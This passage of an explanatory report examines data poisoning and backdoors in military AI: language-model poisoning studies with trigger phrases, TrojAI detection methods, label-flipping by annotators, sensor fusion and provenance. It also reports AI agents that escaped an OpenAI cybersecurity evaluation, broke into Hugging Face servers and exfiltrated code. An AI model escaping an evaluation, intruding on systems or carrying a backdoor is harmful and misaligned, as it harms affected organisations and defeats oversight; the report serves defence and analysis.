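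Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until it meets the trigger and then produces gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(w_i))

*N* is the number of tokens, and p(w_i) is the probability a language model gives to token *i*, given the tokens before it. Random text has a very high perplexity. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

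The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result held across 72 training runs, which also varied the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text.

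Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, rather than on their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In that test, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

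Extra training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that companies apply before release. They also did not test complex behaviours, such as an agent that takes harmful actions in a particular situation.

### Why gibberish does not settle the matter for target detectors

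Producing gibberish is an easy goal because almost any sequence of random tokens counts as success. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without training the model for a further task. A backdoor in a target detector has a more precise goal, since it has to suppress the bounding box around one truck while leaving the other boxes intact.

The triggers also differ. A phrase reaches a language model as the same tokens every time, while a panel on a truck looks different from every height and angle. The attacker would probably need poisoned images that cover this variation, which could raise the number needed above 250. But developers usually run a detector through the same images many times during training, and this repeated exposure to each poisoned image could lower the number.

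The experiments with language models also started from a problem that many military detectors don't have. Web text is so plentiful that 250 documents disappear in it. A force might train a detector on 5,000 labelled images, and 250 would then be 5% of the set. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen images from a set of *N* that contains *m* poisoned ones, the chance of encountering at least one is about

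1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ

A sample of 100 of the 5,000 images would include a poisoned one 99.4% of the time. In a set of a million images, a sample of 1,000 would include one only 22% of the time. Even if the sample includes a clean-label poisoned image, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with it.

Defenders most need to know whether the success of poisoning an aerial detector depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set. The CIFAR-10 attacks altered 500 of 50,000 images, but results from a single dataset size can't show which matters. If the share matters, an attacker who needs 1% has to supply 100 images for a set of 10,000 and 10,000 images for a set of a million. If the number matters, collecting more images gives a force little protection and adds outside sources that an attacker could poison. An experiment could settle this by keeping the number of poisoned images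 constant while enlarging the clean set, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

### Public datasets, downloaded weights and insiders

Attackers can most easily reach stores of data and models that the force doesn't own. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models it uses. They also warn of typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes data under a name that is easily mistaken for a trusted one. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of a typical training collection for language models. The 0.27% is roughly 1,700 times the share that the gibberish attack needed on the largest model. Volunteers may soon correct a false edit, but it only has to last until the text is copied into a training collection.

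Downloaded weights pose a different problem because the buyer often can't inspect the data used to train them. A developer might take a public image model and fine-tune it on classified pictures of vehicles. If the public model contains a backdoor, the classified training may weaken it, as clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but won't necessarily remove it. Souly and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training as inconclusive.

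An intruder with write access to the model file can change the model directly, without poisoned data. In the example with launchers and decoys, the file holds a single number, and changing it from 5 to 5.8 has the same effect as inserting 25 records. A network has millions of weights, so an attacker would more likely copy the file, train the copy to respond to a trigger, and replace the original with it. The TrojAI programme also studied backdoors built into a network's architecture (the design of its layers), which may remain even after the weights are replaced.

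Reese and colleagues point out that insiders with legitimate access can more easily insert triggers, poison datasets or steal weights. A corrupt annotator can poison a dataset through the labels alone.

Shared cloud storage gives more people such access. How much harm one of them can do depends on whether the system limits each user to the permissions their job requires and whether it records what they change.

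### The Army memo on Next Generation Command and Control

In September 2025 a US Army official found both of these protections missing from a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. The Defense Post reports that troops use NGC2 to access planning tools, data models and communication apps from wireless tablets. Anduril, a defence company, was developing the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms under a contract worth about $100 million.

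Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed the memo on 5 September. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," it reads, as quoted by Stone for Reuters. It adds that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Chiulli rated the prototype "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting, undetected access. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log activity, and several outside applications had serious vulnerabilities.

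The Army replied that it had already dealt with the risks. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said it had worked with the developer to find and reduce the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). He said the Army resolved most problems within days or weeks, while one application still needed work (Particle.news). Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and Anduril called the findings out of date. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, likewise presents the memo as a judgement on an early version.

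The memo described a weakness, and the coverage reports no break-in or poisoned data. The memo's complaint about "who sees what" also concerns read access, whereas an attacker needs write access to poison data. The missing log matters more for machine learning, because if an intruder had changed a few hundred training records in such a system, investigators would have had no list of changes to examine. The first sign might have been a model that failed months later.

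The Army has since expanded the programme. Soldiers used NGC2 devices in a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. An exercise can test whether the system works for its users, but it is weak evidence that the access controls would stop an intruder.

### Did the Hugging Face intruders alter any models?

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for developers to download, so a change to one popular file there could reach many users. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that made one of its servers run the attacker's code. This was ordinary hacking rather than data poisoning, because it targeted the computer that processed the dataset and did not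 need to mislead any model.

OpenAI later reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a summary in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

The published investigations of the attack on Hugging Face did not find that anyone had altered stored models or datasets. On 16 July Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said it had verified that its published software packages were clean. A later, more detailed company timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed. Their names suggested a connection with the evaluation, and Hugging Face believes the agents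 were trying to steal its solutions. It found no other customer models or datasets affected. The agents used their own datasets to carry stolen information out, which is different from changing someone else's.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the attackers lacked the ability to publish one. Hugging Face reconstructed only the actions it could recover, about 17,600. Press reports such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the company's statement, so they don't independently confirm it. The incident is good evidence that intruders can reach the systems around a major model store, but it is not a case of model poisoning.

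### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

IARPA began TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether an inspector could detect a backdoor in a finished model without seeing how it was trained. Teams submitted detectors, which the programme tested on models the teams had never seen, and two approaches did best.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model on any images. It is quick and works well on small models when the inspector can compare them with similar models known to be clean or poisoned. As models get larger, the changes caused by a backdoor become too small to stand out.

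Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. In a common form, the computer chooses a pattern *p* and a mask *k*, which marks the part of the image the pattern covers, so as to minimise

Σ L(f((1 − k)·x + k·p), y_t) + λ·Σ|k|

The first sum is small when the pattern makes the model assign many different images *x* to the suspected target class *y_t*, and the second penalises large patterns, weighted by λ. If a tiny pattern switches nearly every image to one class, the model looks suspicious. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, though it takes much more computing.

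The search causes false alarms because it closely resembles the design of an adversarial patch. A small pattern may also fool a clean model, because the model has learned a shortcut such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. Suppose a detector catches 95% of models with planted backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a planted backdoor, only about 16% of the flagged models will have one. The others may still deserve attention, since an adversary can exploit a natural weakness too, but a flag alone doesn't establish sabotage.

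The detectors also tended to fit the models used to develop them. Methods that worked on images needed substantial changes to work on text. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, could also affect the results. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Detection can also be less reliable when a backdoor's trigger works less consistently. In one test of language models, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of only 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely and at worst was about the same as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, performance declined only slightly. The problem is relevant to physical triggers because the everyday objects used as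 triggers in the ImageNet competition worked less than half the time.

Recovering a trigger helps only if a person can recognise it. One TrojAI team entered the same competition with a method that reconstructs triggers and uses an image generator to make them look more natural. Survey participants identified the correct trigger from eight options 92% of the time for a clownfish patch and 85% for a fork, but only 3% for an apple and 5% for wood grain. An attacker who used a texture as the trigger might therefore leave inspectors with an image they couldn't interpret.

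Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. The teams could make a trigger work less often by retraining the model or removing parts of it, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. A force can instead discard the model and train a new one if it still has data it knows nobody has altered.

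## Who labels military data, and what can a corrupted label do?

A military force that replaces a suspect model with a newly trained one still depends on the labels in its training data, and people attach many of those labels by hand. A corrupt annotator is one threat. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes another, an employee of a data supplier who can edit the labels but not the software that processes the data.

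### From a category list to a finished label

Before anyone labels an image, somebody writes a list of categories and the rules for applying them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet and had to decide, for example, whether a toy gun counts as a gun. An army similarly has to decide whether an inflatable tank counts as a tank. The team tried to settle the rules in advance, but its annotators kept finding cases the rules didn't cover, so the team revised a shared table of definitions throughout the project.

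A shared table of definitions keeps annotators consistent, but Volkov and colleagues warn that a wrong definition affects every image of that class. An adversary who inserted one line, such as an instruction to leave vehicles under netting unmarked, could corrupt thousands of labels even though the annotators followed the rules. Comparing the annotators' labels would not reveal the error, because they would all agree.

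Annotators then mark the objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, split this work into small tasks when they relabelled four public datasets. In three rounds, annotators put a point on everything that might belong to a class, with each round adding what the earlier ones had missed. Others drew a box around each point, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. An object that nobody marked in the first three rounds was therefore never classified. Leaving a truck unmarked is a good way for an adversary to create a false negative, but it works only if everyone else who sees the image in those rounds also misses the truck.

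Reviewers settle disagreements about labels by counting votes or by letting a senior person decide. A reviewer who makes the final decision can overrule honest annotators, so an adversary gains more by recruiting such a reviewer than by recruiting an annotator who draws boxes.

Software increasingly proposes labels before people see the image. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet saw up to five boxes from one model and 20 suggested classes from another, and could accept, edit or ignore them. An adversary who corrupted such a model could show every annotator the same false suggestion. The US Air Force wants contractors to use AI to tag data for its Advanced Battle Management System (Host, 2026, *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*), though these tags are not necessarily training labels.

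### Workers who did not know the client

In October 2017, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to sort drone video. Google sent raw surveillance images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that splits large jobs into small online tasks, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). An account executive at CrowdFlower, by then renamed Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, but the article doesn't establish where Maven's labellers lived.

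*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau of Investigative Journalism report republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes $17 million of US military contracts that Appen held between 2005 and 2020. Appen is an Australian company that recruits gig workers. One contract, worth $145,000, was for the unit that equips the Rivet Joint, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. Much of the work that former staff described was transcribing speech, which is a form of labelling.

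A refugee in Kenya told the reporters that he had transcribed muffled Somali recordings without learning what they were for, and that his work was sent back if he made mistakes. The reporters could not establish whether his projects were military, or how the armed forces used Appen's data. A former manager recalled that his team could find only an Italian-to-Somali dictionary. Armed forces may have few people who can check transcripts in a language with so few reference works, which would make a false transcript harder to catch.

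In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes her own work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where she marked tortoises and solar panels in aerial and satellite images for a client called GeoHIVE. One day the task was to mark "border crossings", and the examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. A set of 10 to 15 images paid 25 to 65 cents. She feared that someone would use the labels to catch people, and stopped after a few sets. She later found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which held US defence and homeland-security contracts, but she never learned who had ordered the task. She also writes that the workers in the Appen report contributed to systems used to surveil Palestine and Venezuela, which is a stronger claim than the report makes.

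Tech Policy Press reports that platforms often give projects nicknames and require workers to sign non-disclosure agreements. But clients can still be identified. The Toloka platform showed who had commissioned each task, which allowed the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) to find gig workers drawing boxes around people for two Russian companies that were training facial-recognition software.

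These reports describe workers who did not know who their client was, but none describes a worker who deliberately mislabelled military data, or a government that recruited one. But the reporters were investigating pay, secrecy and consent, not sabotage, and a careful saboteur's labels would look like ordinary mistakes. Hiding the client makes it harder for a hostile worker to find military tasks, but the images can reveal that a task is military. A hostile state might not need to know the client, because it could have its workers mislabel every military vehicle they saw.

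At least some American labelling work now goes to a company that specialises in classified data. In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, asked for bids on a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years (NGA, 2024). The labels will support Maven's detectors, among other programmes. The agency chose Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up founded in 2020, in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* reports that agency officials call Sequoia the US government's largest AI labelling project so far.

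Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, is one of Enabled Intelligence's partners, but nothing in the coverage suggests that crowd workers will label Sequoia's images.

### How often honest annotators are wrong

Penquitt and colleagues had experts check samples of the original labels in their four datasets. The datasets in the first three rows show everyday scenes or streets, and KITTI consists of images recorded from a car.

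| Dataset | Visible objects with no label | Labelled objects with the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 13.1% | 3.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 1.4% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 3.4% |

The KITTI figure is high partly because it includes parts of the images that the dataset's creators had marked as "don't care". The wrong-class figures come from small samples and could be off by one to three percentage points. After the team relabelled the data, with at least 11 people voting on each object, between 3.8% and 11.6% of visible objects still had no label.

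Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of ImageNet's original test labels to be wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 6%, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts the figure at about 20%. The estimates differ partly because a third of the images show objects from more than one category, so a label can be correct but incomplete. Errors are also unevenly spread across classes. When ecologists helped check 13,450 ImageNet pictures, mostly of wild animals, the error rate was 12% overall but more than 90% in some classes. An untrained annotator may find two variants of an armoured vehicle about as hard to tell apart as two kinds of snake.

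A saboteur can hide among these errors. Comparing COCO's 5,000 validation images with the new labels revealed 16,219 missing boxes. If someone had deliberately left out another 250, those would make up 1.5% of the total, and each would look like an oversight. But most of the accidental omissions involve small or unclear objects. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators clearly agreed on, only 2,685 boxes were missing, and another 250 would make up 8.5% of the total. An auditor who concentrates on large, obvious objects is therefore more likely to notice sabotage, but not where the vehicles are small.

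### Random errors, systematic errors and targeted flips

A random error is a slip that could have happened on any image. A systematic error recurs under the same circumstances, for example because the labelling instructions are wrong. In a targeted label flip, a saboteur changes the labels on a chosen kind of object, which affects the model in the same way as any other systematic error.

Suppose annotators label images of trucks and tractors and flip each label at random with a fixed probability below 50%. Most images of any kind of truck will still be labelled "truck", so a model with enough examples can still learn the correct label. Now suppose that trucks under netting make up 1% of the dataset and a saboteur relabels 60% of them as tractors. This changes only 0.6% of the labels, but most trucks under netting are now labelled "tractor".

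Experiments with random errors broadly support this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping between 5% and 20% of the labels on small images lowered the accuracy of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, by at most 0.75 percentage points. Two simpler models, which separate classes with straight boundaries, lost visibly more accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the developer has already paid for the training by the time tests reveal such damage.

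The pattern of labelling errors can matter as much as their number. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) removed 25% of the boxes from video used to train a drone detector. When the omissions were scattered among the frames, the detector found fewer drones but also gave fewer false alarms. Removing the same share in continuous runs reduced performance much more, because it left no labelled examples of the drone in certain poses. A saboteur who could remove only a fixed number of boxes would therefore do more damage by removing every box from one stretch of video than by spreading the omissions throughout.

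The strongest reported result for targeted label flips comes from *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026). Dahme trained a neural network to recognise six types of vehicle from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. After he relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, 0.5% of all labels, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

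The half a percent figure understates the attack, because the training set had only about 182 trucks and the 48 flipped labels were 26% of them. About three-quarters of the truck labels remained correct, so a model that followed the majority should still have recognised trucks. The small number of trucks and the much larger number of cars probably explain part of the collapse. If the clean model had recognised nearly all trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, but average accuracy didn't change, so the clean model may already have confused many trucks with other classes. Dahme also lists a test with 192 flipped truck labels, which is more trucks than the training set contained. The paper is also a single-author preprint with three training runs per setting, so the 95.7% result needs independent replication.

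His argument about average accuracy doesn't depend on that figure. If a class makes up a share β of the test set, then even getting every member of it wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most

ΔAcc ≤ β

If a type of launcher appears in 1% of test images, misclassifying every one lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Dahme recommends checking accuracy separately for each class, which would expose the failure immediately, provided that the test labels are correct.

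The test labels may contain the same errors as the training labels, since the same company may label both sets under the same instructions. If netted trucks are left unmarked in the test images too, a model that misses them can still get a perfect score. The KITTI dataset provides an accidental example. Penquitt and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv8-L, which had been trained on the original labels, and found a mean average precision of 74.7% against those labels but 26.7% against a fuller new set. A more general detector, Grounding DINO, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, probably because some of its apparent false positives were real objects that the original labels had omitted. Some of YOLOv8-L's drop occurred because KITTI's original labels deliberately ignore parts of each image, but testing against those labels couldn't have revealed the drop, whatever its cause. A separate team should therefore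 label the test set, using instructions it has checked for itself.

### What a vote of three annotators can stop

Many projects give each image to several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators decide between "truck" and "tractor", and each independently errs 5% of the time. The vote is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The vote therefore errs 0.725% of the time, about a seventh as often as one annotator. If one of the three always lies, the vote fails whenever at least one of the honest pair errs:

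1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

| Annotators | How often the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| Three honest | 0.725% |
| Two honest, one who always lies | 9.75% |
| One honest, two who agree on the same lie | 100% |

With one liar, the vote is wrong about 13 times as often, and more often than a single honest annotator working alone. But a liar who answers wrongly every time is easy to identify because he disagrees with his colleagues on nearly every image. One who lies only about trucks under netting is harder to identify because his other labels look normal.

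Adding annotators makes the vote more reliable, but using 11 instead of three takes almost four times as much labour per object. If three of the 11 collude and the other eight each err 5% of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.6% of the time, slightly less often than with three honest annotators. Six colluders would control the vote.

Volkov and colleagues note that majority votes among labellers reduce random errors but leave systematic bias in place. Similarly, extra reviewers of a target can't catch an error in a source they all share. Volkov and colleagues also cite a finding that, for finely divided categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten labels from a crowd.

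### Hidden test items, random assignment and vetting

A project can mix images with known answers into each annotator's work. Suppose every annotator receives 20 of these test images, all showing trucks, and the force investigates anyone who mislabels four or more. It would investigate an honest annotator with a 5% error rate only 1.6% of the time, but would always investigate a saboteur who mislabels every truck. If the saboteur instead deliberately mislabels one truck in five and has the same 5% error rate on the rest, he would get 24% wrong on average and be caught about 74% of the time.

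The test can catch a bad labeller only if the hidden pictures include what that person mislabels. If none of the 20 trucks has netting, someone who mislabels only netted trucks will pass. Someone who flips labels only when a backdoor trigger is in view will also pass if no hidden picture contains the trigger. The answers to the hidden pictures must also be correct, and labellers must not be able to tell which pictures are tests. On a platform with thousands of workers, colluders can compare their tasks and identify the pictures that keep reappearing.

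Random assignment makes it harder for colluders to land on the same image. If 5% of a large pool of annotators are colluding and the system picks three people at random for each truck, two or more colluders will meet on only about 0.7% of the trucks. Honest mistakes, alone or combined with one colluder's vote, raise the share of trucks the vote gets wrong to about 2.7%, compared with 0.7% if everyone is honest. If workers can pick their own tasks, colluders can choose the same ones. One person with many accounts can also defeat random assignment, because the system draws accounts rather than people.

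Vetting deals with that problem better than with the others. When a company knows who its annotators are, an adversary can't join by opening accounts and has to recruit, coerce or impersonate an employee. Training also reduces ordinary mistakes, which makes deliberate ones easier to notice. But a cleared annotator sees real military images and knows which ones matter, and colleagues may be slower to suspect him. Vetting also doesn't help with a mistake in the category list. Washington Technology quotes Enabled Intelligence's chief executive on the company's "rigorously trained and skilled workforce", but a company's description of its own staff doesn't establish its error rate.

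### Can software find the false labels?

The usual way to find wrong labels is to compare each label with a model's prediction. If a detector reports a truck with high confidence where no one has labelled anything, a person checks the image. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) applied this method to well-known test sets, using an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and crowd workers to judge them.

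Most studies of the method insert artificial errors and count how many the software finds. Penquitt and colleagues instead used the real errors they found by relabelling, and their results are below.

| Method, tested on COCO | Share of flagged items that were errors | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Check every object that the detector reports without a matching label | 2.1% | 98.3% |
| Check only the detector's most confident reports | 37.9% | 51.1% |

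The exhaustive check requires looking at about 48 items to find one error. The shorter list misses nearly half of the errors. It did better on KITTI, where it found 62% of the errors and 57% of the items it flagged were real errors. This simple ranking scored higher than three more complex methods on all four datasets. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains a model on deliberately damaged labels, reports similar precision on COCO, where 35 of 85 flagged items were real errors.

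In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026), Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues found that their method reliably exposed wrong classes but had difficulty with boxes in the wrong position, which a saboteur could exploit. In the drone-detector experiment, shifting the boxes by amounts typical of human error lowered the detector's objectness scores and significantly reduced its performance. Small displacements also distort tests. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shifted the test boxes of a driving dataset by realistic amounts, and a detector's score fell by more than its lead over the next-best detector. An auditor who found displaced boxes would still have to rule out honest causes, including the false satellite positions described earlier.

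Against a deliberate attack, the choice of model matters more than the ranking method. A detector trained on the corrupted labels may have learned the same false rule, in which case it won't flag the labels that follow it. A model trained on other data avoids this problem, but a public one may never have learned to distinguish the military vehicles in question. The auditor could train a separate model on a small set of labels from trusted staff. A saboteur who knew about the audit would then concentrate on blurred or distant vehicles, where any model has low confidence and its disagreements rank low on the list.

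### When reviewers accept the machine's suggestion

Showing annotators a proposed label changes some of their answers. Penquitt and colleagues had people classify the same objects with and without a proposal. The proposals came from earlier annotators rather than a machine. For kitchen objects in COCO, seeing the proposal raised the share of people choosing the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points on average. The rise was 7.0 points in Pascal VOC, and there was none in KITTI's road scenes. Proposals seem to have more influence when objects are hard to recognise, so the label on a blurred shape at the edge of a frame may be much more vulnerable than the label on a clearly visible truck.

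The effect also undermines the vote of three, because all three annotators see the same proposed label. If a false proposal of "tractor" raised each annotator's error rate on trucks by the largest of those amounts, from 5% to 21.8%, the vote would be wrong about 12% of the time instead of 0.725%. An adversary could cause this by corrupting the software that proposes labels, without recruiting anyone. Those amounts were measured on kitchen objects, so they are a poor guide to the exact number for vehicles.

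Two studies found similar behaviour outside object detection. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked AI-filled labels on tables of emissions data had a weak tendency to report too few errors. People who viewed AI favourably left more errors in place, while sceptics were more accurate overall, though they sometimes changed correct answers. The quality of the suggestions on the first three screens didn't affect how people treated the next seven, so briefly exposing staff to bad suggestions may not make them more careful. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions swayed crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but it leaves open whether experts would resist better.

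Banning machine proposals would also remove a useful check on human mistakes. On a set of difficult ImageNet pictures where the language model GPT-4o's labels differed from those of trained annotators, the annotators changed or extended their labels in about half the cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label better than either alone. A force can keep this benefit by asking annotators for their own answer before they see the machine's. It can also withhold proposals on a random sample of images and compare the results. If annotators find netted trucks in the sample but accept empty frames elsewhere, that suggests a fault in the proposing model.

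## How can a force detect and withstand attacks at these points?

A camera model trained on false labels may miss a truck under netting that a radar still detects. Data fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors, can therefore limit the damage even if the force doesn't know where the adversary attacked. How well it works depends on the rule for combining the outputs and on whether the sensors fail for different reasons.

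### How should three sensors vote?

Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect a real target 70% of the time, and their failures are independent. Under a majority rule, the system misses the target when only one sensor detects it or none does:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216

If three sensors each miss a target 30% of the time, independently of one another, a system that requires two of them to agree misses it 21.6% of the time, a modest improvement. A system that accepts a detection from any sensor misses the target only when all three do, which happens 2.7% of the time.

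If an adversary blinds the camera, both remaining sensors must detect a target to form a majority, so the system misses 1 − 0.7² = 51% of targets. One working sensor alone would miss 30%. Under the any-detection rule, the two remaining sensors miss 9%.

Accepting any detection increases false positives. The table assumes that each sensor reports a nonexistent target 5% of the time. The last column covers the case where an adversary has made one sensor report a target constantly.

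| Rule | Misses, all sensors working | Misses, one sensor blinded | False positives, all sensors working | False positives, one sensor always reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 2.7% | 9% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 51% | 0.725% | 9.75% |
| All three | 65.7% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Across 1,000 empty fields, the any-detection rule produces about 143 false alarms and the majority rule about seven. The any-detection rule works well against jamming but poorly against decoys and false signals, so a force needs some idea of what the adversary will try to choose sensibly between the rules.

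If a system registers that the camera is blind, it can do better than either fixed rule by weighing the evidence instead of counting votes. With these figures, a detection multiplies the odds that a target is present by 0.7/0.05 = 14, and no detection from a working sensor multiplies them by 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. No detection from a sensor known to be blind leaves the odds unchanged. An adversarial patch does more harm than a jammer in this respect, because the patched camera appears to work and the software treats the missing detection as evidence that the field is empty.

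### The Uber crash and failures that sensors share

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zhang and colleagues use the official accident investigation as a case study in combining sensors. The car carried lidar, radar and a camera. The camera did not detect the woman until two seconds before impact, although investigators considered the road adequately lit.

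In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, so on average it kept less than a second of her path. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary. It never had enough history to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that an unusual case for one sensor may be unusual for another too, which can defeat a majority vote. In the Uber crash, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. But the team also infers that the car used whichever sensor reported at each moment, which would mean it took no vote at all. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and the investigators reported that this would have prevented the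 collision. The crash therefore supports keeping those positions more strongly than it counts against majority voting.

The RAND team recommends keeping a track of each object. The system maintains a list of objects and tries to match each new detection to one of them, whatever class the model assigns. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a truck stands at a certain spot, and the system has marked its camera and radio receiver as jammed. One radar detection raises the chance to 12%, a second to 66% and a third to 97%. A majority vote among the sensors would never accept this truck, because only the radar can detect it. However, the calculation assumes that the radar's errors are independent from one look to the next, so a decoy that returns the same echo every time would also reach 97% after three detections.

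Shared failures also change the voting figures. Suppose the enemy parks one target in ten under a concrete roof, where no sensor can detect it, and each sensor still averages 70% over all targets. Each sensor then misses 22.2% of the targets in the open, and the any-detection rule misses

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11

This is 11%, four times the 2.7% calculated for independent sensors. The figure for the majority rule hardly changes, at 21.4%. A force that tested each sensor separately would not notice the difference, because every sensor would still score 70%.

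Using several types of sensor helps against some attacks, since a printed patch won't fool a radar or a radio receiver. But Zhang and colleagues overstated the benefit in 2022 when they wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and that a system with several types would probably defeat them. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues had already designed 3D-printed obstacles whose shape hid them from software that combined both sensors. An enemy crew can also counter each sensor separately, by hanging netting against the camera, setting out reflectors against the radar and switching off its own radio. These measures can be simple, and their main drawbacks are the equipment and time they take and the loss of the crew's own communications.

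### What a signature proves about an image

Fusion can't detect whether somebody has altered an image since the camera recorded it. To find such changes, a force needs provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from and how it has changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, puts provenance near the top of its advice.

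The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. If a camera signs the hash of each image, as developers sign a model update, anyone with the public key can check that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since.

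To record later changes, the agencies recommend a signed ledger to which people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous hash in each new one,

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

where H is the hash function and *r_i* is the new record. An intruder who edits an old record changes every hash after it, so he would also have to replace every copy of the latest hash that other people have kept. NSA and its partners advise that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, and that even a permanently cropped or resized image should get its own entry. Before each training run, the developers check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

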